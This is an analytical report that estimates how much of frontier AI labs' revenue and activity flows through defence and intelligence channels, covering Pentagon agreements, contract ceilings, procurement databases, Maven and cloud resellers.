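# How Much Frontier AI Work Goes Through Defence and Intelligence Channels, and How Fast That Could Grow

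## What counts as a national-security share and how to compute it

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train AI models that are at or near the best available. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. These labs sell mostly to businesses and consumers, but also to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

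In the United States, the buyers include the Department of Defense, the military services, and intelligence agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Some buy directly from a lab. Others get the same models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or inside software from a contractor such as the data-analysis company Palantir. Government money that reaches the lab this way is indirect revenue. A national-security channel is any route by which defence or intelligence bodies pay for, use, host or direct a lab's work, and the national-security share is the percentage of the lab's total that goes through such channels.

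The size of the share matters because national-security status often takes work outside the rules for civilian AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that companies sell, or that governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A system sold to both hospitals and armies is still covered. The White House's 2025 rules on how US federal agencies use AI exclude national security systems, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified records. Regulators and the public would lose sight of very little if half a percent of frontier AI work had national-security status, but of a good deal if 30% did.

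### The formula and its five uses

The calculation is a single division:

national-security share = national-security amount / lab total

The numerator and denominator have to cover the same period and use the same unit, and the denominator has to include everything in the numerator. If a government runs Claude on a computer it owns, a count of Anthropic's own machines would miss that computer, so an analyst has to add it to both the numerator and the denominator.

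Revenue is the easiest of the five quantities to check, because governments publish many of their contracts and listed companies publish accounts. It shows roughly how much a lab depends on a buyer, but it is a poor guide to how much the buyer uses the lab's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for one dollar, so an agency could have thousands of users while contributing almost nothing to revenue.

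A count of users shows how far a tool has spread, but it gives someone who asks for one summary a month the same weight as an analyst who works with the model all day. It also leaves out software agents that run without a person operating them. For a mass-market product, the military's share of users must be small however widely the military adopts it, because the total is so large. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). One percent of that is 10 million people, more than three times the entire workforce of the US Department of Defense.

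Compute, meaning the chips that train and run models, comes closest to measuring the work itself. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the total speed of the chips being counted. Training is hard to allocate because a lab trains one large model and then sells it to everybody, so there is no factual answer to how much of that training was for the army. The simplest convention counts only chips that run models for government users or adapt models for them, and leaves shared training out of the numerator. This gives a low share for a lab that trains a great deal and serves few government users, even if those users get the full benefit of the training.

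Staff numbers can show commitments that financial figures miss, such as a team that a lab hires a year before the first large payment arrives. But many engineers split their time, and a security clearance shows only that a person may see secrets, not how much of their time goes to government work.

The share of model versions is more informative when the numerator includes only those that a lab trains, tunes or configures for government users and does not offer to the public. If it includes every version that a defence agency can buy, the share may come close to 100%, since agencies can often buy what everyone else buys. Counting only government-only versions shows whether the state has something that outsiders cannot examine. However, it does not measure how much anyone uses those versions, and it counts a change of settings the same as a newly trained model.

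### Three definitions of the numerator

Which bodies belong in the numerator is a matter of choice. Three definitions are useful, and each wider one contains the narrower:

- Narrow: defence and intelligence agencies only.
- Middle: those agencies, plus the nuclear-weapons laboratories and homeland security.
- Broad: all of the above, plus defence contractors and allied governments.

The narrow definition fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase and has the cleanest records, but it classifies work by the agency responsible rather than by its purpose. It therefore misses Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear warheads, because they belong to the Department of Energy. The middle definition includes them, but it also brings in some work that has little to do with security, since the weapons laboratories do civilian science too and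 the Department of Homeland Security runs disaster relief as well as border control. A few offices are harder to place. The Coast Guard is part of Homeland Security, but it belongs in the narrow count because it is both an armed service and a member of the US intelligence community.

The broad definition is the hardest to apply because it includes defence work that reaches AI labs through contractors. A contractor that buys access to Claude may use it for both a missile programme and a hospital client. Only the defence part counts, and the contractor rarely publishes the split. The same money can also be counted twice. If an army pays a contractor $50 million and the contractor passes $2 million of it to a lab, the lab's national-security revenue is $2 million.

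A hypothetical lab shows how much the share depends on these choices. Suppose it has annual revenue of $10 billion, 100 million users, computing capacity of 500,000 H100-equivalents, 5,000 staff and 20 model versions.

| Quantity | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 million (0.6%) | $100 million (1.0%) | $300 million (3.0%) |
| Users | 500,000 (0.5%) | 600,000 (0.6%) | 1.5 million (1.5%) |
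| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1,000 (0.2%) | 3,000 (0.6%) | 8,000 (1.6%) |
| Staff | 40 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) | 75 (1.5%) |
| Government-only versions | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |

This lab's national-security share could be correctly reported as 0.2% or 15%, depending on what is measured and what counts as national-security work. Neither figure means much unless its author states the quantity and definition used.

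### Ceiling, obligation, payment and annualised revenue

Government contracts come with several dollar figures, and journalists tend to put the largest in the headline. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, but it doesn't commit the government to spending any particular amount. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four labs have ceilings of $200 million each. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, and a payment is money it has handed over. Revenue is what the lab records when it delivers the service, which may be before or after the government pays.

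Suppose the invented lab signs a two-year agreement with an army. The ceiling is $100 million, the army obligates $10 million for the first year, and after six months it has paid $4 million. Dividing the whole ceiling by one year's revenue gives 1.0%, which is wrong because the ceiling covers two years. Spreading the ceiling over both years gives 0.5%. Dividing the first-year obligation by one year's revenue gives 0.1%. Dividing the payments by six months of revenue gives 0.08%, less than a twelfth of the headline 1.0%.

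Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a calculation that adds money from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Annualising works well for steady subscriptions but badly for government work, because agencies often pay in lump sums. For example, if an agency makes a single payment of $12 million in March, annualising that month gives $144 million a year.

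Dates matter just as much when a lab is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The share of revenue from a government customer that paid a steady $5 million a quarter would have fallen from 0.36% to 0.03%.

### Bounds when part of the evidence is secret

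Some contracts are classified, so the documented amount is only a minimum. The sensible response is to give two numbers:

lower bound = documented amount / largest plausible total

upper bound = (documented amount + the most that could be hidden) / smallest plausible total

The difficult part is estimating "the most that could be hidden". A lab's own accounts can set an upper limit. If 90% of revenue demonstrably comes from consumers and commercial customers, then all governments together account for at most 10%, including secret contracts, because a company's total revenue includes its classified sales even when it cannot describe them. A buyer's budget can also set a limit if it is specific enough. The US government publishes little more than yearly totals for intelligence spending, and the 2024 total for its national intelligence programme, $76.5 billion, is useless as a cap on what one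 lab might receive because it is larger than OpenAI's whole annual revenue.

For the invented lab, suppose that the documents show $60 million, that a budget line limits hidden spending to $400 million, and that estimates of total revenue run from $10 billion to $12 billion. The lower bound is $60 million out of $12 billion, or 0.5%, and the upper bound is $460 million out of $10 billion, or 4.6%. Without further evidence, there is no reason to think that secret spending is half of its maximum, so the midpoint is no better an estimate than any other point in the range. The width of the range is also worth reporting, because it shows how little outsiders know.

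### The revenue totals

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. The best recent figure for its annualised revenue is about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which Forlini takes from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. That figure had barely changed in two months.

Anthropic's numbers are firmer, because the company had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an early figure of $16.8 billion. The amended filing gives an unaudited $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). The amended figure is the better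 denominator, though the two differ by only about 1%.

The two labs' revenue totals are not directly comparable because both sell partly through cloud companies and book those sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's $20 as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which would be $80 here. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. US accounting rules allow two firms with the same business to reach different conclusions.

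The accounting method makes a large difference to OpenAI's revenue. Several outlets put its annualised revenue at $70 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that this figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted a like-for-like comparison. A government contract worth $100 million a year is 0.20% of the lower figure, $50 billion, and 0.14% of $70 billion. The method matters less for Anthropic. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that the switch to counting only its own share would cut revenue by about 6% to 10%, which would bring the third quarter down to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion.

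The numerator has to follow the same convention as the denominator. Procurement records show the full $100 the government paid in the example above. Dividing that by a total that includes only the lab's $80 overstates the share.

For Google and xAI, the available figures are only rough substitutes for AI sales. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report Gemini or DeepMind as a separate business. The nearest segment is Google Cloud, which had $30.7 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and computing, so a Gemini contract is a smaller share of its revenue than of AI sales alone.

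The closest available total for xAI is the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which was $7.56 billion in the same quarter. The segment combines Grok with the social network X and with computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). SpaceX did not break this revenue down by customers' industry in its filing (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), so we cannot calculate a defence share from its accounts.

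Scaling the quarterly figures up to a year shows how much national-security money it would take to reach a share of 1%.

| Lab | Nearest public total | Annualised | 1% of that, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole company, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Anthropic | Whole company, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | $680 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | $123 billion | $1.2 billion |
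| xAI | SpaceX's AI segment, third quarter of 2026 | $30 billion | $300 million |

Adding these rows together would not give a total for the industry. Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity out of what its customers pay for Claude, so some dollars appear in both companies' revenue.

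## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI labs

The Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. These agreements are the best-known case of defence money going directly to frontier labs. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US armed forces. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million in all.

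All four are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses them for prototypes. CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", software in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the software would support.

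OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about cyber defence, helping service members and their families get health care, and making purchasing data easier to examine. The Pentagon's contract notice, reproduced by the procurement-data site HigherGov, covers "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means roughly running the organisation). Both descriptions can be true, but only the notice makes clear that the deal included combat uses from the start.

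OpenAI's agreement was originally for one year, but its end date later moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The notices for the other three agreements listed July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but their entries on HigherGov run to July 2027, and Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years.

### What the released documents show

Outsiders had little more than these announcements until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The main account is its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The documents cover the original agreements and later amendments, but the government redacted large parts of them.

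The labs agreed to prototype tools that would give the military an advantage or help it make decisions, for uses from combat and intelligence to logistics. According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

The agreements cover a good deal besides software. All four provide for information sharing in both directions. The Pentagon may give the labs test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and they comment on its AI strategy. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join military staff in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real-world situations. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries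 use AI and to run seminars on responsible use.

Another item is "risk forecasting", in which the labs predict what could go wrong with the next generation of models so that new capabilities do not surprise the military.

Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Some of the released pages may also differ from what the parties signed. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the pages is marked as a draft. But according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that one disputed OpenAI document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days after that said it was not the final text. OpenAI calls it an early draft. If one draft was released,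 others may have been too. The information-sharing terms are more likely to match the signed agreements, because they appear in all four companies' documents.

### Ceiling against obligation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, all called the $200 million a ceiling. At signing, the Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported at once. In spring 2026, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, by the journalist Jack Poulson, reported that the obligation was still $2 million "despite widespread claims of its $200 million value".

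HigherGov's latest entry for OpenAI's agreement, dated 31 March 2026, shows the extra year and a one-dollar increase in value, to $1,999,999. The increase was presumably made for bookkeeping reasons.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $10 billion when it signed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, and about $50 billion in November 2026. Combining the two revenue figures with the two contract figures gives four percentages:

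| Contract figure | Against $10 billion (June 2025) | Against $50 billion (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, $200 million | 2% | 0.4% |
| Obligation, $2 million | 0.02% | 0.004% |

In June 2025, 2% was a fair figure for the most this deal could add to OpenAI's revenue, because the agreement was due to last about a year. When the term doubled, the ceiling fell to $100 million a year, or 1% of OpenAI's revenue at signing.

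The 0.4% compares the same maximum with OpenAI's current revenue, so the fall from 2% came entirely from OpenAI's growth. The agreement's share could still reach 0.7% if the Pentagon spent the remaining $198 million between the start of December 2026 and the middle of June 2027. OpenAI would take in about $27 billion over those six and a half months at its November rate.

The defence money OpenAI can be shown to have under this agreement is 0.004%, or 0.002% a year spread over the two-year term. This is only a lower bound on what the Pentagon pays OpenAI.

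The timing of the March entry is one reason for caution. OpenAI and the Pentagon had extended the agreement to classified networks in February 2026, which seems like a large addition to the work, but the public entry a month later shows only one more dollar. The Pentagon may be paying through a different contract, possibly a secret one, or through a cloud company that hosts the models. OpenAI may also have taken on the extra work for very little money, or the database may be out of date. The public records do not show which explanation is right.

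The other three companies started with the same obligation, $1,999,998 each, which brings the total for all four to about $8 million against combined ceilings of $800 million. The entries for Anthropic, Google and xAI date from August 2025, so they would not show any money the Pentagon added later. The table spreads each ceiling and obligation over two years and divides the result by each lab's nearest public revenue total for late 2026, annualised as before.

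| Lab | Date of latest entry | Ceiling, share per year | Obligation, share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| Google | August 2025 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

Even if the Pentagon spent the maximum on all four agreements, each would average less than half a percent of these totals per year.

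### Why direct awards are hard to see

The four agreements don't appear on USAspending.gov, the site most people use to look up US federal spending. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements like these are exempt from disclosure there because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. Someone who searched the site for them might conclude that they don't exist.

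The main public source for such agreements was the Federal Procurement Data System. According to Poulson, the government began phasing out anonymous access to this database under the current Trump administration. In late February 2026, its main website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, another government site, where they need an account to see the same records. The government also tightly limited automated queries, which researchers use to search thousands of contracts at once. The older system's data feed still worked when Poulson wrote.

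OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, shows how easily an award can go unnoticed. The one-year, $3.5 million contract began on 16 October 2025 and was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government, 75% more than the obligation under its better-known $200 million agreement. Poulson found only one earlier discussion of it written by a person, a LinkedIn post by a procurement-analysis company.

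The HigherGov entry matches Poulson's figures but doesn't make clear what OpenAI sold. It describes the purchase only as "AI platform training". The service code, U012, is for information technology courses, which suggests that OpenAI was teaching Cyber Command's staff rather than training a model for them. But the entry also classes the agreement as a prototype, which is an odd label for a course. The price may include software licences as well as lessons, but nothing in the entry confirms this.

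Cyber Command's contract could have a higher ceiling than the $3.5 million that its entry lists as the full potential value, all of it obligated. The entries for the four CDAO agreements also put the potential value at about $2 million and describe it as fully funded. The $200 million ceiling appears only in the Pentagon announcement that HigherGov prints alongside them, and there is no such announcement beside the Cyber Command entry.

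The right entry can be hard to find. The xAI agreement is under the name AIQ Phase LLC, and neither "xAI" nor "Grok" appears in it. It can be identified because its number comes directly after those of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreements, and it has the same amount and buyer. OpenAI's CDAO agreement lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, although according to the Pentagon's notice, most of the work would happen around Washington.

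Some entries in the official procurement databases are false. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, entered two invented one-dollar subcontracts to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system, and that they were still in the databases months after he reported them. Lovelace says he could have entered any amount. Several years earlier, Poulson had found an invented $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself. Analysts who add up procurement data therefore need to check large entries against another source.

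Adding the Cyber Command contract raises OpenAI's documented total from $2 million to $5.5 million. This more than doubles the lower bound, but the share rises only from 0.004% to 0.011% of $50 billion. Ten more overlooked contracts of the same size would bring it to 0.08%. Only a large hidden contract could make OpenAI a defence company, and the most likely place for one is the intelligence budget.

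### Secret intelligence contracts

Intelligence agencies work with the labs, but there is almost no public evidence of how much they pay. Poulson reports that Anthropic has collaborated with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, but he gives no contract value for either. Anthropic said when announcing its 2025 award that its earliest federal deployments were in national security and had begun more than a year earlier. The CDAO agreement was therefore not the company's first national-security channel, and the agreement's entry in the database would not include what earlier customers paid.

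In March 2026 OpenAI's head of national-security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use OpenAI's services under the classified-network agreement. Fortune (2026) lists the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among those excluded, and any of them would need a separate contract modification. The exclusion does not cover the CIA, which is not part of the Pentagon. It also did not prevent the Cyber Command contract, which was active at the time. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, although Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led both it and the National Security Agency at the same time.

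Members of Congress have also complained about this lack of information. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the secretary of defence that his department had given no details of the contracts' scope or substance, except that they allow all lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full text of the contracts.

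Published intelligence budgets give a rough check on how much of a lab's revenue could come from intelligence agencies. The US national intelligence programme received $76.5 billion in 2024. That figure does not cap payments to any one lab, but it can be used to work out how much of the budget they would take up. To provide 1% of OpenAI's revenue, intelligence agencies would have to pay it $500 million a year, or about 0.65% of the 2024 programme, which is a lot for one software supplier but not impossible. To provide 10%, they would have to pay $5 billion a year, or about 6.5% of a budget that also has to cover satellites, listening stations and tens of thousands of staff.

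A secret share of 10% is therefore very hard to believe at 2024 budget levels, but 1% is possible. The military's separate intelligence budget would raise the limit somewhat.

### Whether the exchange is worth more than the money

Judging by these figures, the 2025 agreements seem to matter little to the labs' finances. TechSpot took this view in June 2025, even though it assumed OpenAI would receive the full $200 million and the company was then a fifth of its present size. Anthropic does not depend on the $2 million the Pentagon has obligated to it. Its projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, while it was in open conflict with the Pentagon, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites.

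Revenue was arguably not the purpose of the agreements. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the awards were meant to draw on the labs' technology and talent, and CDAO's announcement also listed helping the companies understand national-security needs as an aim. Two million dollars would pay for only a handful of a frontier lab's engineers for a year, which is little for two years of prototypes, briefings and exercises. OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT to federal agencies for one dollar, which GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, called a "deep discount", also suggests that OpenAI wants the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate revenue.

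Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to spell out the extent of the collaboration, and that the labs are far more closely involved in the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. The contract terms support her account of what the parties agreed to do, but they are weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. The labs gained permission to receive military datasets and threat briefings, but The Intercept did not report how many briefings took place, how many people attended or how many datasets were shared. The same clause could cover a lab that sent two people to a meeting every few months and one that reorganised a research team around military problems.

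The value of the information is also open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts so far have contained little evidence and tended to stress dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products. If she is right, the exchange could give the labs considerable influence over their customer without providing good advice.

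The 2025 prototype agreements may have helped labs get onto classified networks, but companies could get there without one. Three of the four labs, all but Anthropic, were among the eight companies with classified-network agreements in May 2026, and The Intercept traces the tools on those networks back to the 2025 prototypes. The other five companies were Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, none of which had received one of the 2025 awards. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model to the public.

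The exchange may also continue without these contracts. OpenAI said in early 2026 that the Pentagon planned a working group of lab leaders, cloud providers and its own policy and operations staff. Labs could join such a group without being paid, and their participation would then not appear in procurement data.

The strongest reason to take the exchange seriously is that all four contracts include the phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Suppose a lab accepts a military test dataset, finds that its model does badly on it, and fixes the weakness in the next general release. The Pentagon has then influenced a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The lab has earned nothing extra and has made no government-only version, and under the usual convention the training would not count as national-security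 compute. Any measure of the national-security share would include, at most, a few hours of staff time for this change. The released papers allow this kind of influence but contain no evidence that it has happened.

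## Defence AI spending that reaches labs through contractors and cloud companies

Public records show only about $8 million legally committed to the four labs under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. The military spends far more on AI from contractors and cloud companies, and some of that money reaches the labs. Nobody publishes how much, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### The Brookings count

The broadest recent count of federal AI contracts comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched Leadership Connect's large repository of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as they had in 2022 and 2024.

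| Period | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Defense Department's share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

Potential value is the total of the contract ceilings. In the latest round, the Defense Department had $90.7 billion, and the Department of Health and Human Services was second with $138 million. Defense's lead was much smaller by number of contracts, with 1,319 of the 1,743, or 76%. Defense's 98.9% share of potential value therefore depends on a limited number of very large ceilings.

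The latest figures in the Brookings report cover about two and a half years, although the report calls them the 2026 budget. Obligations over that period average roughly $2.8 billion a year, up from about $400 million a year in the previous round. That is a sevenfold rise, compared with elevenfold in the raw totals.

Some of the report's numbers are inconsistent. It lists 657 Defense Department contracts in the 2024 round, although the whole dataset had 489, so the larger number may be cumulative. It also attributes 98% of spending to two industry codes, but the obligations listed under them for new contracts total less than $400 million. Denford and colleagues mention that many contracts have no industry code yet, which may explain the gap. The totals are reliable enough to show rapid growth, but not for fine comparisons.

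### Why $91.8 billion is not lab revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion. The $91.8 billion is not a year of lab income. If it were, the government, mostly the military, would be providing more than three-quarters of the two companies' revenue.

The keyword search can overstate AI spending. It counts the full value of a radar upgrade if the description mentions one AI feature, and in military writing "AI" can also stand for air interdiction. Denford and colleagues describe no step for removing such matches. The search can also miss large AI purchases. A Pentagon notice reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract* describes the purchase only as "Maven Smart System software licenses". If the database entry has the same wording, the search missed one of the military's biggest orders for AI software.

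Contract ceilings distort the total more than keywords do. Agencies had obligated only 8% of the potential value, most of which is in contracts where the government sets the price order by order. Many of these are IDIQ (indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity) contracts, which fix the terms and a spending limit but leave the purchases for later.

In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement merged 75 existing contracts, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). If its database entry mentions AI, it accounts for 11% of the Brookings total, although part of it is business that Palantir already had. Some large contracts produce very little. A 2018 Army deal with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, produced no effective prototype before the Army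 reassigned it to Anduril (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

Most of the suppliers are not labs. Booz Allen Hamilton, Accenture Federal Services and Palantir had entered the market by 2024, and large established vendors dominated it by 2026. These vendors sell consulting, software and engineering, and may use a frontier model, a cheaper model or no model for any given project.

The data appear to exclude other transaction agreements, the type that the Pentagon signed with the four labs. The Brookings report never mentions them, and its contract categories, such as "cost-plus-fixed-fee" and "full and open competition", come from the ordinary procurement rules. Including the four labs' agreements would hardly change the total, because their $8 million would be 0.1% of the obligations.

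### The route through Maven

The Maven Smart System is the clearest example of an indirect sale. Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to find people and objects in drone footage. The Smart System grew out of it, and combines many kinds of military data on one screen to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. Palantir is the system's main software supplier, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

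Money can pass from the military to a lab in four steps:

1. A military command orders Maven licences under the Pentagon's contract with Palantir.
2. Palantir's software connects the command's data to a language model. Palantir doesn't develop large language models of its own, as The Information notes, so the model comes from another company.
3. The model runs on servers approved for secret data. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir supplied the secure software and Amazon Web Services the cloud, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.
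4. The lab charges for the use of its model, either directly or through the cloud company.

The public record doesn't show whether Palantir or the agency pays for Claude. Palantir may include the model in its own price. But it also sells software that customers run in their own cloud accounts, and an agency with such an account could pay Amazon for Claude separately, in which case the payment wouldn't appear in Palantir's books.

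Maven's contract started in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million and a first order of $153 million, as reported in Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected a large increase in demand from military users. According to the notice, funding will be set with each order.

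Demand for Maven has grown. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that it had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

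Even so, Maven could add only a little to a lab's revenue. The contract's ceiling averages about $255 million a year over five years. If all of that went to Anthropic, whose model Maven used before the company's dispute with the Pentagon, it would be 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The real figure must be much lower, because the money also pays for Palantir's software and staff. However, Maven licences are also available under the Army's $10 billion agreement, so this contract may not cover all spending on the system.

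Use of Maven can grow without frontier labs earning more. The wider programme includes software that recognises targets in images, which doesn't require a chatbot model. In June 2026 Palantir announced an AI engine for US agencies that runs on Nvidia's Nemotron models (Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). These models are open for anyone to download, so an agency could use them heavily without paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

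### Cloud companies and specialist firms

The military's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, dates from 2022 and covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Toh and Ayoub put its ceiling at $9 billion and the orders so far at $1 billion. Intelligence agencies have a separate arrangement with the same four companies and IBM that is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years.

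Most of this spending presumably goes to storage and ordinary computing, and only part of it pays for model use. When a cloud company resells another firm's model, it passes much of that part on to the lab. Google owns both the cloud and the model, so the money doesn't go through another company.

A group of smaller firms makes commercial models usable with secret data, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches a protected library for relevant documents that she has permission to see. It passes them to a commercial model on a secure server, and the model writes an answer without being trained on them. This keeps an analyst who works on Iraq from using the chatbot to find the names of agents in China.

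German describes three such firms. Unstructured converts messy files into a searchable form, Arize AI tests finished systems for errors, and Ask Sage sells an interface that lets officials query several approved models. About 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, which does around 65% of its business with the Defense Department. Ask Sage is the most likely of the three to pay labs for model use. The other two can earn money from the same project without buying anything from a lab.

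Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told German that this was "probably a $2 billion market". He gave no calculation, and founders tend to overstate the size of their markets. The defence-analytics company BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage for $250 million. Buyers usually pay several times annual sales for a growing software company, so Ask Sage's annual sales were probably well below $250 million.

Defence spending can also reach labs through weapons makers. Toh and Ayoub mention a team led by the software company Applied Intuition that won a place in a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest. The team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. A search of procurement records for "OpenAI" could easily miss that kind of use.

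### Palantir's government share

Palantir is an example of a company that does a large part of its business with governments. Its annual filing, *Form 10-K*, reports that governments provided $2.40 billion of its $4.48 billion in revenue in 2025, or 54%. US agencies paid $1.9 billion of that.

The government share of Palantir's revenue has since slipped because commercial sales grew faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir had revenue of $2.313 billion, with $1.168 billion from commercial customers and the other $1.145 billion, or 49.5%, from governments (the Chinese finance site 金融界, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Its US commercial sales passed its US government sales for the first time that quarter (Dina, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026).

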